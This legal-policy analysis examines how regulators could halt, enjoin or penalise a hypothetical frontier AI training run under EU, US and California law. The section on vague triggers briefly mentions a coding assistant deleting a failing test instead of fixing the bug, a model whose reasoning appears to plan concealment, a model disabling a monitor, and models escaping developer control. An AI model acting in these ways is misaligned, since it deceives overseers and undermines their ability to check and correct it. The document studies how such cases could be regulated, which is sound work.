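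Article 93 is a weak tool for stopping a training run. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development of a model before the provider places it on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before release. The measures are also mostly designed for released products, since nobody can withdraw or recall a model that isn't on the market.

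A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the test for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training uses more than 10^25 operations. The Commission also interprets a provider's duty to manage systemic risks as covering the model's whole life, starting with its main training run. So the Commission might learn of the hypothetical run early, and could later penalize the company for careless training if it released the model in Europe. But if the company hasn't placed the model on the market by day 30, the Commission would struggle to use Article 93 to stop the run.

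### When the state may act before a hearing

The US Constitution doesn't always require a hearing before the state acts. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a warehouse so they could destroy it as unfit to eat. The warehouse argued there was no emergency, because frozen poultry would keep for three months and that left time for a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the legislature could let officials destroy bad food before a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards and recover damages from the inspectors if the food had been good.

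Like the warehouse, the invented company could argue that its saved model would keep, so the authorities could lock it away and hold a hearing before deciding whether to delete it. Its case would be stronger than the warehouse's, because an inspector can judge rotten poultry by looking at it but nobody can judge a half-trained model that way. A modern court would also examine closely whether the company could actually recover its losses later.

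A federal statute required inspectors to halt surface mining immediately if it endangered the public or threatened significant and imminent environmental harm. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), mine operators complained that they got no hearing first. The Supreme Court upheld the procedure because safety justified quick action and prompt review followed. An operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, and the order would lapse after 30 days without a hearing at or near the mine. The Court accepted that inspectors would sometimes make mistakes, as they do under any regulatory programme.

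Courts generally use three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop a man's disability benefits before holding an oral hearing. The factors are the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how much extra procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost and burden of the extra procedure.

The private interest in the hypothetical case is large but mostly financial. If the chips sit idle, a ten-day halt costs the company $100 million, or half a percent of its annual turnover. The company may also lose ground to competitors, which is harder to compensate. It would still be in a better position than a disabled person waiting for benefits, who the Court thought could wait for a full hearing.

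The risk of a mistake is probably the authorities' weakest point. They have one employee's documents and no reply from the company. If there is a 30 percent chance that the documents are wrong, an immediate ten-day halt has an expected cost of $30 million in wrongly idled chips. A one-day inspection that cut the chance of error to 5 percent would reduce the expected cost to $5 million, while the run would advance by only one percentage point. These probabilities are made up, but a judge would want to know why the agency hadn't spent a day checking.

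The government's interest in halting the run before a hearing depends on which safeguard is missing. If the weights are exposed to thieves, every day of delay risks a loss that no court can reverse, so an immediate halt is much easier to defend. If the company only failed to publish its safety protocol, the public gains very little from halting the run before a hearing. An agency that wanted its order to survive a court challenge would inspect on day 30, require the company to secure the saved weights that day, and halt the run before a hearing only if the inspection confirmed a serious gap.

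### Objections and ways an order can fail

Many of the triggers are vague. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises both the California and the federal proposals for this. The Kill Switch Act, for example, defines losing control to include a system pursuing any goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug has arguably done that. Developers see such behaviour often, so DHS could claim an incident at almost any company.

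The same bill also counts a system's concealment of an "intention" as a trigger, but nobody can reliably measure intention. Suppose monitoring software flags a passage in the half-trained model's reasoning that looks like a plan to hide something. The company's researchers say the passage is meaningless, and the agency's researchers disagree. If the trigger requires proof of intention, the agency will probably lose at the first serious hearing. A trigger based on what the model did, such as disabling a monitor, would be easier to defend.

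Legislators can reduce this problem by listing specific breaches and requiring the agency to publish its tests in advance. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by requiring the secretary to apply any relevant methods the Commerce Department has published and attach the results to the finding. But this requirement has no effect if the department hasn't published any.

Political misuse is a more serious worry. Officials could halt a company that had criticised the president, or spare one that had donated to him. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) discusses the Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's models and raises the question of whether such decisions depend on the personalities of a few officials. It notes that the Treasury Secretary had reportedly been the contact for complaints about one model, although he didn't directly oversee AI testing.

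Both the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act require the usual safeguards of written reasons and reports to Congress. These make it harder to invent an emergency, but they don't reveal emergencies that officials ignore. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring outside assessors to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, which would at least create a record that the secretary had been warned. It still leaves the decision to one political appointee, who must consult the department's AI security official but doesn't need that official's agreement. Requiring that agreement would be a fairly simple improvement. A proposed California ballot initiative, which the state's Legislative Analyst's Office has summarised, would instead have a commission issue emergency orders.

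Critics also object to any halt before a court has reviewed the evidence. Anthropic's draft federal bill would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reported that other federal agencies could not halt a model's development, deployment or internal use on their own.

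Requiring a judge's approval first is a good protection against political misuse, and it can be quick if a judge is available that day. The high threshold is a bigger problem. On day 30 the authorities can show that safeguards are missing but not that a billion-dollar disaster is near, so the judge would have to refuse. A better compromise might let the agency halt the run itself, with the order lapsing after seven days unless a judge extended it. An unjustified order would then cost the company at most about $70 million in idle computing.

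Slow review can make a hearing worthless. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a full hearing, but it found the procedure unconstitutional because he could have served the whole suspension before getting a decision. A company could make much the same argument about a training run. If the company stops the run on day 30 under the Kill Switch Act and petitions two days later, the secretary's five days end on day 37. An appeal might then take many months, and the order, which never expires, would stay in force during that time unless the court suspended it.

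The opposite rule, suspending every order while the company appeals, would be worse for the authorities. The company would need to keep the case going for only 70 days to finish its model.

An order based on wrong facts does less damage when review is quick. Suppose the employee's documents are two months old and the company has since installed every safeguard. The mistake costs $40 million if an inspector visits on day 33 and the agency lifts the order the next day, but $450 million if nobody checks until a 45-day order expires.

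Under current American law, the company might recover none of this. In 1989 the Food and Drug Administration blocked Chilean fruit after reporting cyanide in two grapes. Growers and importers sued for their losses, claiming the agency's laboratory had been negligent. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1995 because the government is generally immune from suits over officials' discretionary decisions. A legislature that wants companies compensated for wrongful stop orders would have to create that right. The British rule of paying only for unreasonable orders is a sensible starting point, because an agency would have to pay if it didn't bother to inspect, but not for every honest mistake.

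## Injunctions: asking a court to halt training

If no agency can halt a training run, or the company ignores an agency's order to stop, the state has to ask a judge for an injunction. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general seek one for any violation. The company gets a fairer hearing from a judge than from the agency that accuses it. But judges take time, and the company can usually keep training until the judge rules.

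### From complaint to permanent injunction

A case starts with a complaint, in which the state sets out the facts, the law it thinks the company broke and the order it wants. Filing the complaint doesn't halt training, and the trial may be more than a year away, so the state would ask for temporary orders the day it files.

The quickest of these is a temporary restraining order. Under federal Rule 65, a judge can issue one without notifying the company only if sworn facts clearly show that immediate and irreparable injury will occur before the company can respond (reprinted in Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026, *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*). The order then lasts at most 14 days, although the judge can extend it for another 14 for good cause. On two days' notice, the company can ask the judge to lift it.

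In the invented case, the state would struggle to justify leaving the company out of the first hearing, because one more day of training changes little. Its best argument would be that a warning might prompt the company to copy the saved model to another site, which takes only a few hours. The state could ask for an order without notice that only forbids moving or deleting the files, then argue about the training run the next day with the company's lawyers present.

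A preliminary injunction lasts until the case ends, and a judge can issue one only after the company has received notice. The state must show that it will probably win at trial and, in federal court, that waiting would probably cause irreparable harm. Judges often decide these requests on sworn written statements. Rule 65 lets a judge bring the trial forward and combine it with the injunction hearing. That would suit a dispute about a 100-day training run, though the company would object that it couldn't prepare a full defence in three weeks.

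To get a permanent injunction, the state must prove the violation, normally by a preponderance of the evidence, and persuade the judge that money alone wouldn't solve the problem. A permanent injunction has no fixed end date, but the company can ask the court to change it if the facts change.

In federal court, either side can immediately appeal a decision on a preliminary injunction, but generally not one on a temporary restraining order. The appeal may take many months, so whether the order stays in force during that time matters most. The company could ask the appeals court to suspend the order, but would have to make a strong showing that it was likely to win the appeal.

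In California, an appeal generally suspends an order that requires someone to act, but not an order that forbids an action. An order to stop a training run would therefore probably stay in force during an appeal, while an order to delete the weights would be on hold until the appeal ended. This is reasonable because only the deletion is irreversible.

### The four-factor test

Federal judges use a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008) to decide whether to grant a preliminary injunction. The plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order is in the public interest.

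In *Winter*, conservation groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar during exercises off southern California, because they believed it injured whales and dolphins. The lower courts had held that a plaintiff with a strong case needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court held that the harm must be likely, and that in any case the Navy's need to practise finding submarines plainly outweighed the groups' interests.

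This requirement is the biggest obstacle to halting a training run, because nobody can show on day 30 of the run that a catastrophe is likely. Experts might be able to testify honestly only that there is a small chance of a very large disaster.

A different way of thinking about injunctions would treat that chance as enough. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products*, Judge Richard Posner proposed that a court should grant a preliminary injunction if

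P × H(plaintiff) > (1 − P) × H(defendant)

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, H(plaintiff) is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and H(defendant) is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it.

Suppose the state has a 70 percent chance of winning, and a 28-day halt would cost the company $280 million in idle chips. The right side of the formula is then 0.3 × $280 million, or $84 million. Dividing by 0.7 gives $120 million, so the order is justified if 28 more days of training would cost the public more than that on average. For a disaster that would do $100 billion of damage, a 0.12 percent chance, or roughly 1 in 800, is enough. A chance that small is not "likely", so a judge who followed *Winter* strictly would have to refuse the order.

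The state could avoid this problem by pointing to a smaller but much more certain harm. If the law requires safeguards before training and the run finishes on day 100, no judge can enforce that requirement for that run afterward. The company would answer that the harm isn't irreparable because a court could order the finished weights locked away until the trial. That answer is weaker if the missing safeguard is the one that protects the weights from theft.

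Part of the *Winter* opinion helps the state. The U.S. Supreme Court thought it relevant that the Navy had used sonar in those waters for 40 years, and that the case did not involve a new activity with completely unknown effects. Training a model larger than any before it is closer to a new activity. But the Court made this distinction in passing and didn't decide what a plaintiff would have to show in a case involving such an activity.

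Other parts of the ruling would help the company. The conservation groups' main legal claim was that the Navy should have prepared an environmental impact statement, so the Court saw no basis for stopping the sonar exercises while the Navy prepared one. Likewise, if a company had failed to publish its safety protocol, a judge could order it to do so and let the training run continue. The Court also deferred heavily to naval officers' predictions about military readiness, so the company might find a defence official to testify that the country needs the model.

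### Why an agency gets no easier test

Until 2024, some federal courts applied an easier test when the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, asked for an injunction. The Board needed only reasonable cause to believe that an employer had broken the law, and a judge had to find an injunction "just and proper". In practice, a substantial, non-frivolous legal theory could be enough to show reasonable cause.

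Starbucks challenged this test after firing seven workers in Memphis who were trying to unionise. The Supreme Court ruled on 13 June 2024 that judges must apply all four factors from *Winter*, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney*. It also refused to make judges defer to the Board's preliminary view of the case, which Justice Clarence Thomas called a "convenient litigating position." Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that the four factors applied but would have given the Board some deference. She pointed out that the Board had received nearly 20,000 complaints in 2023 and authorised only 14 requests for injunctions.

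A federal AI agency would probably face the same test. Even if it employed the country's best experts on model security, it would still have to persuade a judge that the company's safeguards were inadequate.

The ruling's practical effect may be smaller than it sounds. *Labor Law — National Labor Relations Board — Deference* (2024), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, cites research on the period before the ruling. Courts that used the easier test refused nearly half of the Board's requests, while courts that already used all four factors refused about 30 percent. The Board may have brought stronger cases where it knew the test was harder.

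The comment also argues that judges can still give weight to a decision by an administrative law judge, an official who hears evidence inside the agency. An AI agency could therefore strengthen its request for an injunction by holding a hearing first. But the labour board's judges took an average of 286 days to settle or decide a case in 2021, so an AI agency would need a far quicker procedure.

Congress can also change the test. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, judges weigh the equities and consider how likely the commission is to win, but the commission does not have to separately show irreparable harm. An AI bill could copy that wording.

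### California's presumption of public harm

California already has a test that suits a government plaintiff better. It comes from *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a California Supreme Court case about a hazardous-waste site. The county argued that the permit it had given the operator covered only waste from geothermal plants and pesticide users, but the operator was also accepting waste from heavy industry. A county official reviewed two months of records and found that about 66 percent of the waste came from outside those two groups.

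The county's law specifically allowed the county to seek an injunction. The court held that in such a case the government must first show a reasonable probability that it will prove the violation. The judge then presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the potential harm to the defendant, because the legislature has already decided that the activity is harmful and that an injunction may be the right response.

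The defendant can challenge the presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm. If it succeeds, the judge compares the actual harms and considers how strong the government's case is. The waste company stood to lose substantial revenue but failed to show such harm, because it could still process the permitted waste.

The invented company would probably have trouble too, since a 28-day halt would cost it only 1.4 percent of its annual turnover. Its better argument would be that it might permanently lose its lead over competitors.

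According to a note by the law firm Severson, the presumption also applies when the government asks a judge to order a company to do something, although judges examine such orders more closely. Under a law like SB 1047, California could therefore rely on the presumption when seeking an order to install a shutdown switch. Under SB 53, the attorney general would have to argue that the injunction clause in the Unfair Competition Law is enough.

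Even under an easier test, a court can take months to decide. Imperial County asked for its injunction in February 1981, and the trial court held hearings on nine days between May and July and issued its order in August. At that pace, the hypothetical training run would finish more than three months before the judge ruled.

### Suing without a statute

A private group that wanted to halt a training run would first have to show standing, the legal right to bring the case. In federal court, a plaintiff needs an injury that is concrete, personal and either actual or imminent. The defendant must have caused it, and a court order must be able to help.

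In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that the government would intercept their calls with people abroad. The Supreme Court held that they had no standing, because the injury had to be "certainly impending" and theirs depended on a chain of guesses. A plaintiff suing to stop an AI training run would depend on a chain at least as long. The company must finish the run, the model must be dangerous, the company must release it or lose control of it, someone or something must cause a disaster, and the plaintiff must be among the victims. If each of these five steps has a 50 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 3 percent.

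The Court has sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead, but the plaintiff would still have to show that the risk is substantial. Another difficulty is that an AI catastrophe threatens everyone, and federal courts usually reject complaints that merely express the public's general interest in good government or obedience to the law.

An injury shared by many people can still support a lawsuit if it is concrete. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the state could sue over greenhouse gases partly because rising seas were already covering its coastal land. Nobody has a comparable loss from a model that is still being trained on a company's own machines.

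A government enforcing its own statute avoids most of these standing problems, because breaking the law is itself an injury to the state that made it. State courts also set their own standing rules, and some are less strict than the federal ones.

An attorney general without a suitable statute could try public nuisance, a claim against conduct that unreasonably interferes with public health or safety. Courts have occasionally granted injunctions for nuisance before anyone was hurt. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical-waste landfill and dig up the waste, because experts testified that the ground could sink and the chemicals could mix and explode. But those experts could examine the soil and identify the chemicals, and the trial still took 104 days.

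Private plaintiffs in federal court must also provide security under Rule 65 to cover the company's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. For a 14-day halt of the hypothetical training run, a judge could demand up to $140 million, which would deter most charities from suing. The federal government doesn't have to provide security, so it can act more easily.

### Contempt of court

If the company ignores an injunction, the state can ask the judge to hold it in contempt. Courts treat a daily fine or a jail term as civil if it ends when the company obeys.

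A fixed fine for something the company has already done is usually a punishment, and a serious fine of this kind requires criminal procedure. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), about $52 million in fines depended on this distinction. In 1989, a Virginia judge ordered a striking miners' union not to, among many other things, block mine entrances, throw objects at company employees or put too many pickets at a site. After 72 violations, he fined the union $642,000 and announced that each further violation would cost $100,000 if violent and $20,000 if not. He later found more than 400 violations and imposed over $64 million in fines, including the $52 million, which was payable to the state and two counties.

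The judge called these fines civil because the union could avoid them by obeying. The Supreme Court disagreed, because anyone can avoid a criminal penalty by obeying the law. The union couldn't reduce a fine once the judge had imposed it, and he was in effect enforcing a whole code of conduct he had written himself. He had required proof beyond reasonable doubt, but the union was also entitled to a jury.

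An order to halt one training run is simpler, because the company is either training the model or not. A judge could therefore impose a daily fine, which should exceed what the company expects to gain from continuing. At $30 million a day, finishing the remaining 70 days would cost $2.1 billion in fines, three times the computing bill.

An injunction is harder to enforce if the company stops training and then secretly restarts. Suppose it trains for a few nights at another data centre and has stopped again by the time the state finds out. A daily fine can't undo that training. If the judge wants to punish the company with a large fixed fine, it is entitled to a jury trial and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The state would then have to follow the criminal procedure it had avoided by seeking an injunction, although prosecutors would only have to prove that the company wilfully broke a clear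 court order, not that it meant to build a forbidden system.

A vague or complicated order creates similar problems. If a judge ordered the company to maintain 40 safeguards and report every week, large fines for scattered violations would closely resemble those in *Bagwell*. Rule 65 also requires an order to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without referring to another document, so "Stop training until you comply with your safety protocol" would not be enough. The order should identify the model and forbid the company to continue training it, or any copy, at any site.

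Elias and colleagues include the provision that extends an injunction to anyone outside the company who knows about it and is "in active concert or participation" with the company. A cloud provider that kept supplying chips for the training run after receiving the order might itself be in contempt. This partly solves the problem of a run divided between four providers, if the state can find them all. Under Rule 70, a court can also appoint someone to carry out a specific act that a party refuses to perform, at that party's expense.

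### The free-speech objection

The company would probably also argue that the injunction violates the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means stopping speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

The closest precedent for restraining dangerous technical knowledge is *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Judge Robert Warren heard both sides and issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March, followed by a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

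Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, and that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a bomb sooner. He relied partly on the Atomic Energy Act, which specifically restricted this kind of information. The government had no such statute in 1971, when the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

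Warren relied mainly on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly restrained the magazine, someone could correct the mistake later, but wrongly allowing publication might result in nuclear war. A state could make much the same argument about a dangerous model. But this argument can justify almost any restraint if the feared disaster is large enough, even when the evidence is poor.

He also had to choose between distinguished experts who disagreed. He considered appointing his own panel but decided it would only produce more opinions. A judge in an AI case would have the same problem, with less settled science to rely on.

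The injunction did not keep the information secret. The government gave up after other newspapers published it, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc*, from Middle Tennessee State University (MTSU).

An order to halt a training run stops computation, and the Supreme Court hasn't decided whether that computation counts as speech. The company's best argument is that it uses the run to create a system that writes. It chooses the data and shapes how the model will answer, much as an editor shapes a magazine. Appeals courts have held that computer code can be speech, and in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The company would argue that if the state can't burden speech by taxing ink, it can't do so by halting a training run.

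The state's best argument is that its order has nothing to do with the content of the model's output. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop that people were using for prostitution, because the state was acting against the prostitution and not the books. A company ordered to stop training a model because it hadn't protected the weights would be in a similar position. It could still publish its research and opinions, and it could resume training once it had secured the weights.

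The state has the better argument if it seeks to halt training because a safeguard is missing. Its case is weaker if it objects that the finished model might explain how to make a pathogen, because it is then trying to prevent the spread of information, and the company could demand the same strict review that a publisher would get.

An injunction is also more likely to work against computation than against publication. The injunction against *The Progressive* became pointless once newspapers had printed the bomb information. Nobody else could finish the hypothetical training run without the saved model and about $700 million of computing, although a competitor might train something similar.

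### An estimated calendar from day 30

The following calendar assumes a federal court, a statute that authorizes injunctions and a judge who treats the case as urgent. The dates after day 30 are estimates.

| Day | Likely step | Share of the run completed if no order has stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | The employee hands over the documents | 30% |
| 33 | The state files its complaint, asks for a temporary restraining order and notifies the company | 33% |
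| 34 | The judge holds a short hearing and grants or refuses the order | 34% |
| 48 | The restraining order expires unless the judge extends it | 48% |
| 55 | The judge hears the request for a preliminary injunction | 55% |
| 62 | The judge decides, just as an extended restraining order would expire | 62% |
| 65 | The losing side asks an appeals court to intervene | 65% |
| 400 or later | Trial | 100% |

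The state would spend the first three days turning the documents into evidence. The employee would sign a sworn statement explaining where they came from and what he or she had personally seen. SB 1047 would have expressly barred the company from using a confidentiality agreement to prevent this disclosure if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the safety rules. The state would also need an independent engineer to explain why the missing safeguard matters.

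The documents would be most useful for showing that the state is likely to win. An email postponing the shutdown test until after the run, for example, would be strong evidence that the company had broken a duty to have a shutdown capability before training. The documents would probably be much weaker evidence of irreparable harm, so the case might depend on the engineer's statement. The company's best reply would be to demonstrate that the safeguard works, because the employee's documents would then hardly matter.

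If the judge grants the restraining order on day 34 and extends it, the chips could sit idle for 28 days before the preliminary injunction ruling on day 62. If the judge refuses the order but grants the injunction, the state still stops the last 38 percent of the run. If the judge refuses both, the company will finish long before the trial.

A cautious judge might prefer a narrower order on day 34. It could require the company to secure the weights immediately and demonstrate a working shutdown within five days. If the company failed, the run would stop on day 39 with 61 percent of the work undone.

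## Civil penalties: size and procedure

If the judge refuses to halt the training run, the state can still sue for a civil penalty. The company can keep training in the meantime, so the threat of a penalty will stop it only if it expects to lose more in penalties than it would gain by continuing.

### The deterrence calculation

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in 1968. A company guided by profit stops if

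p × F > G

where p is the probability that the company will have to pay, F is the penalty it expects if it does, and G is its gain from continuing.

The company pays only if the state discovers the violation, proves it and collects the money, so p is lower than the chance of getting caught. F is usually lower than the statutory maximum, because judges rarely impose it and because a payment due in five years worries a company less than one due tomorrow. G is what the company expects to make by carrying on, minus what it would make from its best lawful alternative. The $300 million that the invented company has already spent doesn't count, because it can't get that money back either way.

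The penalty needed to deter a company depends heavily on its lawful alternative. Suppose the company could pause for 14 days to install the missing safeguards. Its idle chips would cost $140 million, and it might lose another $60 million by reaching the market later, so G, its gain from not pausing, is $200 million. If the company has a 50 percent chance of having to pay, a penalty above $400 million should persuade it to pause.

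Suppose the law forbids the model altogether. If the finished model would earn $3 billion and the company needs another $700 million to finish it, G is $2.3 billion. At the same 50 percent chance, the penalty would have to exceed $4.6 billion. Penalties therefore work much better for getting a company to fix its safeguards than for getting it to abandon a valuable model.

The state can also raise p, the chance that the company pays. If that chance is 10 percent, it takes a $2 billion penalty to offset a $200 million gain. Raising it to 50 percent has the same effect as making the penalty five times larger, and may take only a few good inspectors. New York moved in the opposite direction when it amended the RAISE Act. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended act dropped an annual outside audit and a section protecting employees who report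 safety concerns. The state's general whistleblower law still gives them some protection, but the company in the invented case would never have faced a penalty if one employee had kept quiet.

### When the possible harm exceeds what the company can pay

Anthropic's 2024 proposal relied on liability, which is weak when a disaster could cost more than the company owns. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who could cause more harm than they can pay for take too little care.

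Suppose that training without safeguards creates a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, so safeguards that cost $600 million and prevent the disaster are worth buying. But a company with $40 billion in total assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $400 million. The company therefore expects to save money by skipping the safeguards, even if a court would certainly hold it liable.

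A penalty for the missing safeguards partly solves this problem because the state doesn't have to wait for the disaster. If the company has a 50 percent chance of having to pay, a penalty a little over $1.2 billion would outweigh the $600 million it saves, and the company could afford it. But if the state catches only one violation in a hundred, the penalty would have to exceed $60 billion, which is again more than the company has. Shavell's argument is one of the main reasons to use licences and inspections for risks this large.

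A company could also make itself harder to penalize by training the model in a subsidiary that rents its chips and owns almost nothing. The California Legislature anticipated this in SB 1047, which would have required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable, as far as the law allowed, if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and this would frustrate recovery. The bill would also have voided any contract term that shifted the developer's liability to its customers in exchange for access to its products.

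### What each law would charge for the invented run

The table shows the maximum penalties for the invented company, which has an annual turnover of $20 billion. For daily penalties, the maximum is the total if the violation continues for the remaining 70 days.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Amount for the invented run | Could it apply before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% for later violations | $100 million, then $300 million | Yes, but only after some harm or with an imminent threat |
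| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | $10 million, then $30 million | The same | Mostly no, because its main duties began at deployment |
| RAISE Act as amended | $1 million, then $3 million | The same | Yes, for example if the company broke its own published framework |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million for one violation | Yes, on similar grounds |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions | $140 million, or $1.4 billion | Doubtful, and not if the company has no product on sale |
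| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million | No |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the same figures for RAISE and SB 53, and adds that private citizens can't sue under the New York law. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty under that law.

Only three amounts in the table exceed the $200 million the company would gain by not pausing for safeguards: SB 1047's $300 million for a later violation, the Kill Switch Act's $1.4 billion and the EU's $600 million. None would be much use on day 30, because SB 1047 and the Kill Switch Act aren't law and the EU's rules don't cover an unreleased model. SB 53 could cover such a model now, and the amended RAISE Act could from January 2027, but each has a maximum of only $1 million for a first violation.

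Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, withholds information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a request under Article 93 to make the model safer. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover, including turnover from products unrelated to AI, or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure therefore matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

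The Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine. It must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it, and there is no jury at any stage.

### Fixed, percentage and daily penalties

A fixed penalty is simple, but a start-up owes the same amount whether its training run costs $100 million or $1 billion, and a very large company may hardly notice it. It may also give a company no reason to stop a run that is already under way. A company that broke the law on day one by starting without safeguards already owes the penalty on day 30, and continuing to day 100 may add nothing to it.

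SB 1047's maximum penalty of 10 percent of the computing cost avoids some of this. On day 30, the company has used $300 million of computing, so the maximum is $30 million, and it rises by $1 million for each extra day. But this is only a 10 percent surcharge on the remaining work, which most companies would pay for a model they expected to be profitable. The bill sensibly used the average market price of cloud computing, so a developer that owned its chips couldn't shrink the penalty by claiming that they cost very little to run.

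A fine set as a percentage of turnover matches a company's ability to pay better than a fixed sum does, although it can be too heavy for a firm with large sales and thin profits. A start-up with no sales would owe nothing, which is why the EU needs its €15 million alternative.

A daily penalty, like a daily contempt fine, gives the company a new reason to stop each day, but the rate has to be high enough. A penalty of $20 million a day would raise the cost of the hypothetical run from $10 million to $30 million a day, while a penalty of $2 million would raise it to $12 million. New York's penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement would add $70,000 over the remaining 70 days, although the company would also owe its unpaid share of the regulator's costs.

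The 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate would set a minimum penalty of $1 million per day of violation and no maximum. A judge couldn't reduce the total to a token amount for a sympathetic defendant. But a company that honestly misunderstood a request for documents would face the same minimum as one that refused to cooperate.

### Counting violations

A law that sets a penalty "per violation" also has to define a violation. Suppose the invented company has broken four promises in its safety framework. If each broken promise is a separate violation, the maximum penalty is $4 million under SB 53 and $10 million under the amended RAISE Act, which allows $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other three.

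If each of the remaining 70 days also counts as a separate violation, a single broken promise could cost up to $70 million under SB 53 and $208 million under the amended RAISE Act. The attorney general would certainly argue this, since it turns a trivial penalty into a serious one. But New York's legislature expressly set a daily penalty for missing disclosure statements and not for broken frameworks, and a judge would probably conclude that the omission was deliberate.

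California's Unfair Competition Law caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation. Courts have often counted violations by the number of customers a business deceived, which can produce a large total. A company training an unreleased model hasn't dealt with any customers, so a court might find only a few violations and impose a penalty smaller than the state's legal costs.

The U.S. House text of the Kill Switch Act avoids much of this uncertainty by imposing a penalty for each day of violation. It also directs the Secretary of Homeland Security, when setting an amount below the maximum, to consider factors including the company's culpability, previous violations, good-faith efforts to comply and whether it reported the violation itself. Rewarding self-reporting is a good idea because the state has few other ways to learn about a private training run.

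### When the company can demand a jury

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in federal "suits at common law". The right also applies to new kinds of lawsuits that Congress creates, if they resemble the ones that juries decided when the amendment was adopted.

The leading case on penalties is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tull v. United States* (1987). The government had sued a property developer under the Clean Water Act, seeking an injunction and a penalty of up to $10,000 a day, and the trial judge denied the developer's demand for a jury. The Court held that a jury must decide whether the defendant is liable but the judge must set the amount, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Tull v. United States* (1987). The federal government and Nebraska later cited *Tull* in another Clean Water Act case, *United States of America v. Peckham, Inc*, when they asked the court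 to strike a demand for a jury on the penalties.

In the invented case, a federal jury would therefore decide whether the safeguards were missing, and a judge would choose a penalty between zero and the maximum. This makes the outcome harder to predict, but it needn't delay an order to stop. Judges decide on injunctions without a jury, so the state could ask for a preliminary injunction within weeks and leave the penalty for a later trial.

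Agencies used to avoid juries by imposing penalties themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused George Jarkesy, an investment manager, of misleading investors in two funds. It fined him and his firm $300,000 after a proceeding in which its own officials decided the facts. In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) held that he was entitled to a jury.

The Court looked mainly at the purpose of the penalty. A judge can order a payment without a jury if it only restores what someone lost, but a payment meant to punish or deter historically required one. The SEC's penalty was of the second kind because the securities laws tied it to the defendant's culpability, his record and the need for deterrence, and the SEC didn't have to give any of the money to the victims. The accusation also closely resembled common-law fraud, which juries had always decided.

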